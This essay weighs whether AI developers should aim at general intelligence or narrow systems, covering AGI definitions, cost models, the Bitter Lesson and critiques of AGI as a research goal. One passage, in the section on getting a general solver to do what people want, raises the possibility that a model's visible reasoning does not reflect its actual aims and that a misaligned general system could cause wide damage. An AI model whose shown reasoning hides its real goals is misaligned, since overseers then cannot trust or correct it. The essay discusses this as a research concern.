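# Does It Matter Whether AI Developers Aim at General Intelligence or at Narrow Capabilities?

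## What it means to aim at AGI, and what counts as narrow AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI handles one task or one bounded domain, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. Some of the largest AI developers say they are trying to build AGI. Others build systems for particular jobs, and some critics think all developers should do the same.

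A company that wants AGI and one that wants to sell the best coding assistant may both begin by training a general-purpose model (a single model that people can use for many tasks) on a very large body of text and code, and they may end up with much the same model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could have come from either goal. OpenAI offers it for software engineering and office work, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). If the model would have been the same either way, the goal may be little more than a slogan, though it could still affect how much money a developer attracts or what precautions it takes because of what it expects to build next.

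### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires a system to handle most kinds of work and to operate independently of human direction, and it measures ability by economic value. Money can be counted, but some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and law or custom may keep a system from doing a job it is able to do.

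Both objections come from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. They replace the single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by whether they are narrow or general and by how well they perform compared with people who have the relevant skill. The examples below are their approximate placements from September 2023.

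| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | None yet |
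| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

To be rated general, a system must reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It does not need to perform physical tasks. It also does not need to be deployed, as long as it could do the work.

An older definition does without human beings as a reference point. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In each environment the agent acts, observes what happens and collects rewards, and the total reward can never exceed 1. Its universal intelligence is a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could in principle describe:

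Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue scores very low. It plays chess extremely well, but chess carries a small weight, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward anywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

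Legg and Hutter defend the weights by Occam's razor. They argue that an intelligent agent prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits its data, so a measure of intelligence should reward agents for doing this on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection is serious because the weights determine how much brilliance at one complicated game can make up for failure at many simple ones. K is also not computable, so anyone who wants an actual score has to approximate it.

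### One system under three definitions

GPT-6 Astra shows how far these definitions diverge. Under OpenAI's own definition, it is arguable whether the model counts as AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* finds the clearest progress on the autonomy half of the charter's wording. By OpenAI's account, once the model has a goal, it can research a topic, update records or troubleshoot software largely on its own. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. These scores are hard to interpret because a percentage on a test does not translate into a share of economically valuable work. Brockman personally believes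 that OpenAI has reached AGI, but the launch materials make no formal claim.

The DeepMind grid's definition of AGI doesn't include autonomy. Astra could in principle count as a Competent AGI, which requires performance at the 50th percentile, and still not meet OpenAI's definition, which Morris and colleagues match to the Exceptional level, at the 99th. But nobody can place Astra on the grid with confidence, because Morris and colleagues left the choice of tasks for later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, addresses this. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing systems on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system that falls below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with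 some real work. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for several faculties, including learning and attention.

Legg and Hutter's measure places Astra on a continuous scale with no threshold for AGI, and they are not even sure that humans would score very high on it. The closest practical test is perhaps ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of them. According to Business Standard, Astra scored 62.7% when the test wiped its internal reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when a custom setup let the same model keep that reasoning. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it.

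Unsurprisingly, the public argument about whether AGI had arrived settled nothing. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that it had. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of such claims, replied that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in his own definition (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that a concept this contested cannot guide research.

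### Breadth, performance and autonomy

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different quantities. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, and performance is how well it does them compared with people. Autonomy is its ability to pursue a goal over many steps without human direction. AlphaFold has the highest level of performance but almost no breadth. ChatGPT in 2023 had breadth, but on most tasks it was little better than an unskilled person.

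Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. A language model that summarises documents on request acts as a consultant. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but designers and users choose the level, and a developer could build an AGI that works only when asked. OpenAI's definition seems to exclude such a system, since it would hardly be "highly autonomous". So a developer who adopts OpenAI's definition as its goal is aiming at independence as well as ability, while DeepMind's definition requires only ability.

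"Narrow" is just as ambiguous. It can describe the training, as with AlphaFold, which learned to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It can also describe the finished system, even when the training began broadly. The first GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from 2021, ran on a descendant of OpenAI's general language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. Finally, it can describe what the developer permits. Fried reported that OpenAI restricts Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers, so most customers get a narrower product than the model could support.

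A critic who wants "narrow AI" could therefore be asking for any of these, and the consequences would be very different. Permissions can change overnight, but changing a protein predictor's terms of use would not make it able to write legal contracts.

### How the term arose

The ambition is older than the name. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956, at the start of the field, already had human-level intelligence in view, and in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky was predicting machines that would read Shakespeare and play office politics. Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technologies. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's article, for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing, as Burnell and colleagues recount. (Legg is also the Legg of universal intelligence, and he co-wrote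 both DeepMind papers.)

The term "AGI" caught on because some researchers thought that their field's goals had narrowed. Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and colleagues were training computers to master single tasks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to get back to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as "a pejorative". In her view, it split the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else, whose limited aims looked frivolous. She points out that many of those aims, including game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence. If she is right, the early AGI camp was at least partly wrong about where progress would come from.

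### Where a goal can be explicit

A company's declared aim can appear in its mission statement, a contract, a budget or a training target, and may appear in one of these but not the others.

Mission statements are easy to write and revise. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". This does not quite commit OpenAI to building AGI, because its charter says it will try to do so directly but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) uses the abbreviation AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the charter. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online interpreted Altman's document as a turn away from AGI and towards questions of power, but OpenAI (2026) restated the AGI mission unchanged in its public policy agenda a few weeks later.

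Contracts need a more precise definition of AGI, because the parties must be able to tell whether a condition has been met. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended for years on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter also anticipates agreements of this sort. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Without an agreed definition of AGI, it is hard to see who could establish that this trigger had been met.

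Budgets show what a developer will give up for its goal, but they are hard to interpret. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors in its largest run so far, and that spending would make sense for either an AGI project or a very ambitious software business. Altman attributes the company's habit of buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to a belief in universal prosperity. A budget would be more revealing if it separated the computing power used to serve customers from that used to make AI better at improving itself. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called on all laboratories to devote the vast majority of their computing power to customers, according to a post by Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

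The training target is the quantity that the training process raises or lowers, and for a language model it doesn't show whether the developer is aiming at AGI. In its first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Perplexity measures how well it does so, and is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". A firm that wanted a good general-purpose model but had no interest in AGI would also try to lower perplexity. AlphaFold's developers, by contrast, used a target that applies only to protein prediction.

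### Who declares the goal now

OpenAI and Google DeepMind still use the term AGI, which Burnell and colleagues call a "critical milestone". Meta prefers "superintelligence", which Zuckerberg has defined as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", and has named its research division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Anthropic's 2023 mission statement used "transformative AI", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of "powerful AI" because he finds AGI imprecise. OpenAI, too, increasingly talks about superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman called on laboratories at the end of November 2026 to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes. A developer can now declare superintelligence as its goal while also asking for limits on it.

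General-purpose models are now strong enough that these terms matter in practice. On November 21, 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Raj described it in *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026). Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* treats the hypothesis as unsolved and, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, adds that general-purpose models can still make basic errors in projects with many steps.

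Whether the aim matters then depends on three questions. Do the spillovers of pursuing AGI, meaning its benefits outside the stated goal, make the goal itself unimportant? Who gains from the pursuit? Does an explicit goal change the products developers build and how they handle risk?

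## The case for aiming at general intelligence directly

Most people who aim at AGI do so because they expect one general system to solve more problems, more cheaply, than developers could by working on them one at a time. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Google DeepMind, pitched this to investors as a two-step plan: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." In McDowell (2026), the transcript of a conversation at Stanford, he recalls that the pitch confused investors but that he meant it literally. Solving intelligence meant building AGI, and "everything else" meant above all the big open questions in science and medicine.

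### One solver for many problems

Hassabis found too many questions interesting to tackle in one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help experts in all of them. He wanted a system that learns, because it could take on problems its designers never had in mind.

DeepMind started with video games. In his chapter of *Architects of Intelligence*, Demis Hassabis calls them "just our training domain" for general algorithms that would later work on real problems. In Pong, DeepMind's system received the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen and no other information about the ball's position or speed. For months it couldn't win a point and lost 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent, but eventually it was winning whole games.

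DeepMind's methods for Go carried over, at least in part, to protein folding, as Hassabis and Manyika (2026) explain in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many to check, so AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only those. An average protein could fold into roughly 10^300 shapes, but AlphaFold also had to search only a tiny fraction of them because it had learned patterns from about 150,000 known structures.

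This is good evidence that a method can move from one problem to another. It is weaker evidence for a general solver, because AlphaFold only predicts the structures of molecules, and people had to choose the problem, find the data and design the system. Hassabis says that DeepMind looks for problems with a huge space of possible solutions, enough data (or a simulator that can generate more) and a clear objective. Many problems lack at least one of these. Peace negotiations, for example, have no large dataset and no clear measure of success. A general solver would be most valuable on problems like that, and AlphaFold's success is little evidence that AI can solve them.

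Hassabis doesn't think the benefits have to wait for AGI, either. He told the Stanford audience that, ideally, researchers would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It might have arrived ten years later, he said, but they would have spun off specialised systems like AlphaFold along the way.

In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman asks readers to imagine a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience could do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It needs a lot of supervision and is surprisingly bad at some things. He then asks them to imagine a million of these agents, and finally such agents "in every field of knowledge work". Generality is attractive here because a developer doesn't have to decide in advance which jobs to automate.

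### Sharing the cost of learning

A general system could also be cheaper to train than several narrow ones. A contract checker, a tutor and a coding assistant all need to understand language, and a developer who trains each one from scratch pays to teach that skill three times.

Suppose that a general system has a fixed cost F, plus a cost a for adapting it to each task, while a separate system costs c per task. For n tasks, the general system costs F + an and the separate systems cost cn. The general system is cheaper when

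n > F / (c − a)

With the invented figures F = 1,000, a = 1 and c = 20, this gives 1,000 / 19, or about 52.6, so the general system becomes cheaper at 53 tasks.

| Number of tasks | One general system | Separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 200 |
| 52 | 1,052 | 1,040 |
| 53 | 1,053 | 1,060 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 4,000 |

This result comes mostly from the gap between c and a. If each new task needed its own data and testing even with a general system, a might be 10, and the break-even point would rise to just over 100 tasks. If a were as high as c, the general system would never break even. A low value of a depends on transfer, where training on one task improves performance on another. In Patel's interview *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis says that large models that get better at coding can also get better at reasoning in general, but he describes this as "evidence of some transfer" and would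 like a lot more. Training on one task can also make a model worse at another.

The cost of separate systems could fall too. A developer who starts from an existing general-purpose model might build a specialised system for 5 instead of 20, which would raise the break-even point to just over 250 tasks. This only partly supports the narrow approach, because somebody still had to pay for the general-purpose model.

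The formula also assumes that the general system does each task as well as a specialist would, which we can only verify by comparing their measured performance. And it ignores how often people use the system. A large general model may cost more to run, so a small specialised one could be the better choice for a single task that a company performs a billion times.

F is not really fixed either. Altman's first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On this view, each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the cost. If one step made F ten times larger, the break-even point would rise from 53 tasks to 527. Altman thinks the step would still be worth it, because he believes the social and economic value of intelligence grows super-exponentially as intelligence rises linearly. His case for ever-larger investment depends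 heavily on this claim, but *Three Observations* offers no data or derivation for it. He better supports his claim that prices are falling, citing a drop of about 150-fold in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But cheaper models also help people who build specialised systems on top of them.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use more computing power have, in the long run, beaten systems with expert knowledge built in. He says AI researchers have repeatedly tried building in such knowledge, which critics of AGI sometimes suggest developers should do for particular fields.

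He explains that researchers tend to treat the available computing power as fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But computing power gets exponentially cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Search and learning can use the extra power, while hand-built knowledge often can't and tends to complicate a system in ways that make the power harder to use.

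Sutton gives four main examples. In chess, Deep Blue won in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, methods that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, neural networks that learn what to look for have replaced systems programmed to look for edges and simple geometric shapes. Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* cites two later studies that support him, one covering 20 years of papers from a computer vision conference.

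All four examples are narrow tasks. Sutton's lesson is about methods, so a developer could accept it fully and still build only narrow systems. AlphaFold's developers more or less did this by applying learning to a single problem.

Hassabis doesn't count Deep Blue as a success for general methods. He describes it, accurately, as brute-force search on top of rules that experts wrote by hand, and points out that this approach never worked for Go. AlphaZero, a later system from DeepMind, is a better example for the AGI case because one learning method, based on self-play, produced superhuman play in several games, including chess and Go. Hassabis told Patel that it also needs less search, examining tens of thousands of positions before a move where a traditional chess program might examine millions.

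If the same learning method works in every field, and works better with more data and computing power, developers have a reason to pool their resources in one system. But the lesson supports aiming at AGI only if pooling works better than running the method separately on each task, which again depends on transfer.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods have kept winning but asks for what range of problems this holds. Sutton's examples all have a fairly clear measure of success, such as winning the game or transcribing the right words, so it would be risky to assume the same pattern where people disagree about what a good answer looks like. Sutton also grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. A hospital buying software for next year may care only about that.

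### The value of ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make an economic argument for breadth in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary jobs across the whole economy. They disagree with Hassabis's emphasis on science and with Altman's suggestion that AGI's effect on scientific progress "may surpass everything else".

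They start with the past contribution of research and development (R&D) to growth. US output per unit of labour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of this came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. Private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year, and public R&D brings the total to about 0.4, or roughly a fifth of the growth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

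Labour in general is a much larger target for automation than R&D. Erdil and Barnett put the labour elasticity of output at about 0.6, which means 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. They think this is probably around five times the equivalent figure for R&D. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. Automating the work the economy currently spends most on should therefore create the most value, and the resulting larger economy could reinvest its output and grow faster still.

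Erdil and Barnett find it plausible that the data understate R&D's contribution, because many of its benefits go to firms that didn't pay for it, but they doubt that this is enough to close the gap with labour. Even if R&D inputs drove all growth in total factor productivity (growth that extra labour and capital don't explain), R&D's elasticity would be about 0.3 on the estimates they cite, only half of labour's.

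They also doubt that AI will automate research first and other work later. They took 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, from a US occupational survey, and judged that an AI could do only six of them through abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six was among the five most important. The other tasks involve work such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will be able to do most other jobs too. Their judgments about the tasks are guesses, and medical science is a favourable example for their argument. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis suggests that AI could speed up some kinds of research well before it can replace a laboratory technician.

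These estimates concern economic output, so they leave out much of what people would value about a cure for cancer. Erdil also has an interest in the conclusion, since he went on to co-found Mechanize, a startup "dedicated to fully automating work", according to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

This is still a strong argument for breadth. If the value lies in thousands of ordinary jobs, the number of tasks in the break-even formula is very large. But that doesn't mean one system has to do them all, since thousands of separate products could also automate an economy. The argument also doesn't favour the AGI that Hassabis has in mind. Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to make more money from agents that can browse the web and operate office software than from "Nobel Laureate"-level models for scientists.

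### The subtraction test

Suppose separate narrow systems supplied every capability on the AGI developers' list. One proves theorems, another designs drugs, another handles insurance claims, and so on. Would the world lose anything by not having AGI?

This subtraction test weakens the arguments so far. Narrow systems could in principle solve the same list of problems. A general system might be cheaper, but the results would be the same. Broad automation requires automating many jobs, which could be done with one system or many.

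The best reply is that nobody can list everything people can do. In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg says that people can do so many things that a complete set will never exist. His proposed test for AGI, described in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), takes this into account. The system first has to match typical human performance on a large collection of tasks. Then a team spends a month or two looking for any other cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. A bundle of narrow systems could pass the first stage, because developers could build one for each task, but it would probably fail the second as soon as the team chose a task outside the collection.

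Developers could respond to a new task by building another narrow system. The main drawback is the time this takes. DeepMind started AlphaFold after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and had solved the structure prediction problem by 2020, using data that biologists had spent decades collecting. Four years was acceptable for a problem that had been open for fifty years, but a new pandemic would require a much faster response.

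Someone or something also has to decide which narrow system to use on an unfamiliar problem and how to combine the results. A person can do this, and for many purposes that may be good enough. But software that does it needs to understand tasks from every field on the list, so the bundle now includes a fairly general system.

The reply works only if general systems can transfer what they have learned to unforeseen tasks. Early in 2026, Hassabis said that large language models couldn't learn a new game. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 have made that complaint largely out of date. But learning a job over several months requires continual learning, which Hassabis told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* "has not been cracked yet".

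So the reply succeeds against a fixed list of narrow systems, but it doesn't show how much generality is worth having. A system that could learn any new task in medicine would handle most surprises there without being able to write a novel or run a company. The case for full AGI is strongest if the important unforeseen tasks will be far from anything on today's list, or will need knowledge from several distant fields at once. That could well be true, but it is hard to show in advance because the tasks are unforeseen.

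### Getting a general solver to do what people want

A general solver is useful only if it does what people want, and generality makes this harder to ensure. In a game, the objective is to win, and a biologist can compare AlphaFold's prediction with a structure from the laboratory. Hassabis told Patel that real-world goals are often much harder to specify, because they have to be general enough to cover many situations and specific enough to point the system in the right direction. Developers also can't define in advance what would count as solving a problem that nobody has specified yet.

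Legg thinks that trying to contain or limit a very capable system is "probably not a winning strategy". He thinks developers would instead have to align it by giving it values that lead it to act as people would want. He suggests that such a system should reason step by step about its options, predict the results of each, and judge those results by ethical standards. Patel objected that a system could predict the consequences perfectly and still aim for the wrong ones. Legg answered that people also need to communicate the right values to it, which is more or less the problem Patel had raised. In the 2025 interview he put more weight on monitoring the system's reasoning, but accepted that developers must check whether the reasoning they see reflects the system's actual aims.

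The cost of this work belongs in the break-even formula. If alignment doubled F to 2,000, and checking the system's work raised a from 1 to 10, the general system would need 201 tasks to pay for itself instead of 53. An economy contains far more tasks than that, so the extra cost alone doesn't defeat the case for AGI. An alignment failure could, because a system with the wrong goals can do more damage the more tasks it can perform.

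## The case for many specific goals instead of AGI

Some critics think AGI would be a poor target even if it were perfectly safe. They say the goal is too vague for researchers to know what to build, and that they would achieve more by working on many clearly stated problems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued this at a major machine learning conference in 2025. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals. They accept that all six would exist without talk of AGI, but claim that such talk makes each one worse.

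### Six traps

People fall into the Illusion of Consensus when they share a word and assume that they also share a goal. Salvaggio, who helped to describe this trap, illustrates it in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) with a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI. They started with a system that could do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, moved to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that a calculator could meet the last description. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept disagreement about goals as long as people disagree openly. People also disagree about what privacy means, and this can be useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology.

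Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that a vague goal can let researchers count almost any result as progress, a risk they call "Supercharging Bad Science." In 2022, for example, one group claimed that a model showed "imagination" because it could link particular objects with a wider visual context. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that researchers who make such claims borrow an everyday word without asking whether the model's ability corresponds to the human one. They also think AI researchers confuse engineering with science. Salvaggio compares this to concluding that bridges understand gravity because a bridge bears weight.

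Presuming Value-Neutrality means presenting a political or ethical choice as a technical one. For example, Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence looks neutral, but they chose to weight environments by simplicity rather than, say, by how much people care about them.

In a Goal Lottery, a goal wins because of luck or incentives. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. Neural networks took off in the 2010s partly because chips good at parallel processing had become widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that AGI is another goal that owes its popularity to money and attention. This history is a good argument for backing several approaches at once, but it's hardly an argument against general methods, since the neglected approach turned out to be the more general one.

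Generality Debt builds up when people put off a decision in the hope that a general tool will handle it later. Salvaggio's example is climate change, where some people defend AI's growing energy use by suggesting that AGI will find a way to solve the crisis. The debt can also be technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from handling many tasks to handling data not seen in training, and complain that most papers use the word without defining it. They add that a system with no defined use is hard to test.

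The last trap, Normalized Exclusion, is leaving people out of decisions that affect them. Salvaggio notes that labour unions have had little say in AGI, although its developers mostly agree that they want to transform work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite image recognition software from Google, Apple and Meta that mistook Black people for gorillas, a problem that persisted more than eight years after its discovery. But image recognition is a fairly narrow task, so the case doesn't show that aiming at AGI makes exclusion worse. Their point about computing power is better. Current AGI projects depend on enormous scale, and even top research universities have only a fraction of the computing power that the large companies use.

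The Illusion of Consensus is the trap most clearly connected to AGI, because it concerns the term itself. For the other traps, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give many examples of bad practice but don't compare researchers who aim at AGI with those who don't, so it is hard to say how much of the damage comes from pursuing AGI.

They recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, so that others can judge whether the goals are worthwhile and whether a system has met them. They also recommend that the field pursue many goals by many routes, which might mean sharing computing power more evenly between them. They also want more people to help choose the goals, including users, experts from other disciplines and the workers who label training data.

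### Would a better definition help?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that AGI just needs a better definition. Their main example is Google DeepMind's grid of levels, proposed by Morris and colleagues. They agree that the grid arguably reduces the Illusion of Consensus, because Morris and colleagues separated the disagreements behind earlier definitions. The grid could also make some values explicit if a standards body used the levels to specify which risks it wanted to control. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that someone might fix the traps while keeping AGI as the goal.

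They still reject this reply, partly because people often embrace AGI to give the field a single, unifying vision, which conflicts with their recommendation to pursue many goals. This objection will only persuade readers who already accept that recommendation, and it doesn't apply to a laboratory that pursues AGI without expecting everyone else to join in.

Their argument about hype is better. "Intelligence" and "generality" sound as if they cover every need, so interested parties can project whatever they like onto AGI, however carefully researchers define it. The launch of GPT-6 Astra supports this. Although the DeepMind grid was almost three years old by then, prominent people still hadn't settled on a definition of AGI when they disagreed about whether it had arrived. But dropping the term might not help much either, because people can project the same things onto "superintelligence".

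Finally, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that technology should benefit people, and propose "supporting and benefiting human beings" as an alternative if the field wants a single goal. Hardly anyone would oppose this goal, because it rules out so little. People disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that democratic processes could produce a legitimate answer, but their goal is still much less specific than the ones they ask other researchers to set. So they make a good case that a better definition wouldn't stop the hype, but a weaker one that a laboratory with a precise definition of AGI would be wrong to pursue it.

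### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose a more technical replacement for AGI. Their co-author Yann LeCun won the Turing Award and worked for years at Meta. They first argue that human intelligence is not general. In their view, evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, such as moving around and making plans, and people mistake this for generality because they can't see their own blind spots. They consider Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, good at chess only by human standards, because a programmer can now create a much stronger chess program without great difficulty.

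They then set three tests for a definition of AGI. The goal must be feasible and consistent (a goal described as general must actually be general), and people must be able to measure progress towards it. They think every popular definition fails at least one test.

| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Objection from Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment |
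| Doing pretty much any cognitive task that people can do (Hassabis) | Not consistent, because it leaves out physical tasks and anything people can't do |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not measurable, because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

The consistency objection is mostly about the word "general". A developer could avoid it by renaming the goal "human-level cognitive ability" without changing its work. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters when it describes the end goal of a whole field, because researchers who think human intelligence is general may merely imitate it. This is a fair warning, although a goal of matching or exceeding people doesn't stop researchers from going further.

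Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) is a proposed alternative to AGI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. The measure is how quickly it learns new tasks. Suppose one system scores 90 on today's tasks but needs a month to learn a new one, while another scores 60 today but can reach 95 on a new task within a day. The second system ranks higher on SAI's measure because it learns faster, even though it would do worse on a test of current performance.

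Speed of learning is a sensible thing to measure, especially if the important tasks of the future are hard to predict, but a tester still has to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts. A system might learn card games in minutes but never learn surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks beyond human ability only if those tasks have "utility", but they leave the definition of utility to others.

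SAI is also very ambitious, because "any task" that people can do includes physical work, which DeepMind's definition of AGI leaves out. Some accounts of AGI, such as DeepMind's grid and Legg's proposed test, already cover adaptation. A laboratory that switched its official goal from AGI to SAI might not have to change much.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Goldfeder's team summarises the theorem in less specific terms than the original, as the claim that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem.

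Take a finite set of possible solutions and a finite set of possible scores. A problem f gives each solution a score. A search algorithm a tries m different solutions, never repeating one, and so collects a sequence of scores d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible f. So if every possible problem counts equally, any two algorithms have the same average performance, and a clever method does no better than guessing at random. Wolpert had proved a related result for machine learning a year earlier.

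If three boxes in a row can each contain a prize or be empty, there are eight possible arrangements. The leftmost box contains a prize in four of them, and so does the rightmost, so neither is a better place to start. But if every box to the right of a prize must also contain one, only four arrangements are possible (no prizes, one on the right, two on the right, or all three). Starting on the right then finds a prize immediately in three of the four arrangements, while starting on the left does so in only one. Knowing the structure makes one strategy much better, and the theorem no longer applies.

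Real problems are more like the second case. Nearby points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, sentences follow grammar, and the laws of physics stay the same from day to day. In larger problems, almost all of the functions in the theorem's sum have no pattern, and nobody would want to solve them. An algorithm can do worse than guessing on a huge number of these functions and still be excellent at everything people care about.

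This undermines the theorem as an argument against AGI. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simpler environments more weight, so one agent can score much higher than another. The definitions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ even more from the theorem's uniform average, because they cover only human work or human cognitive tasks.

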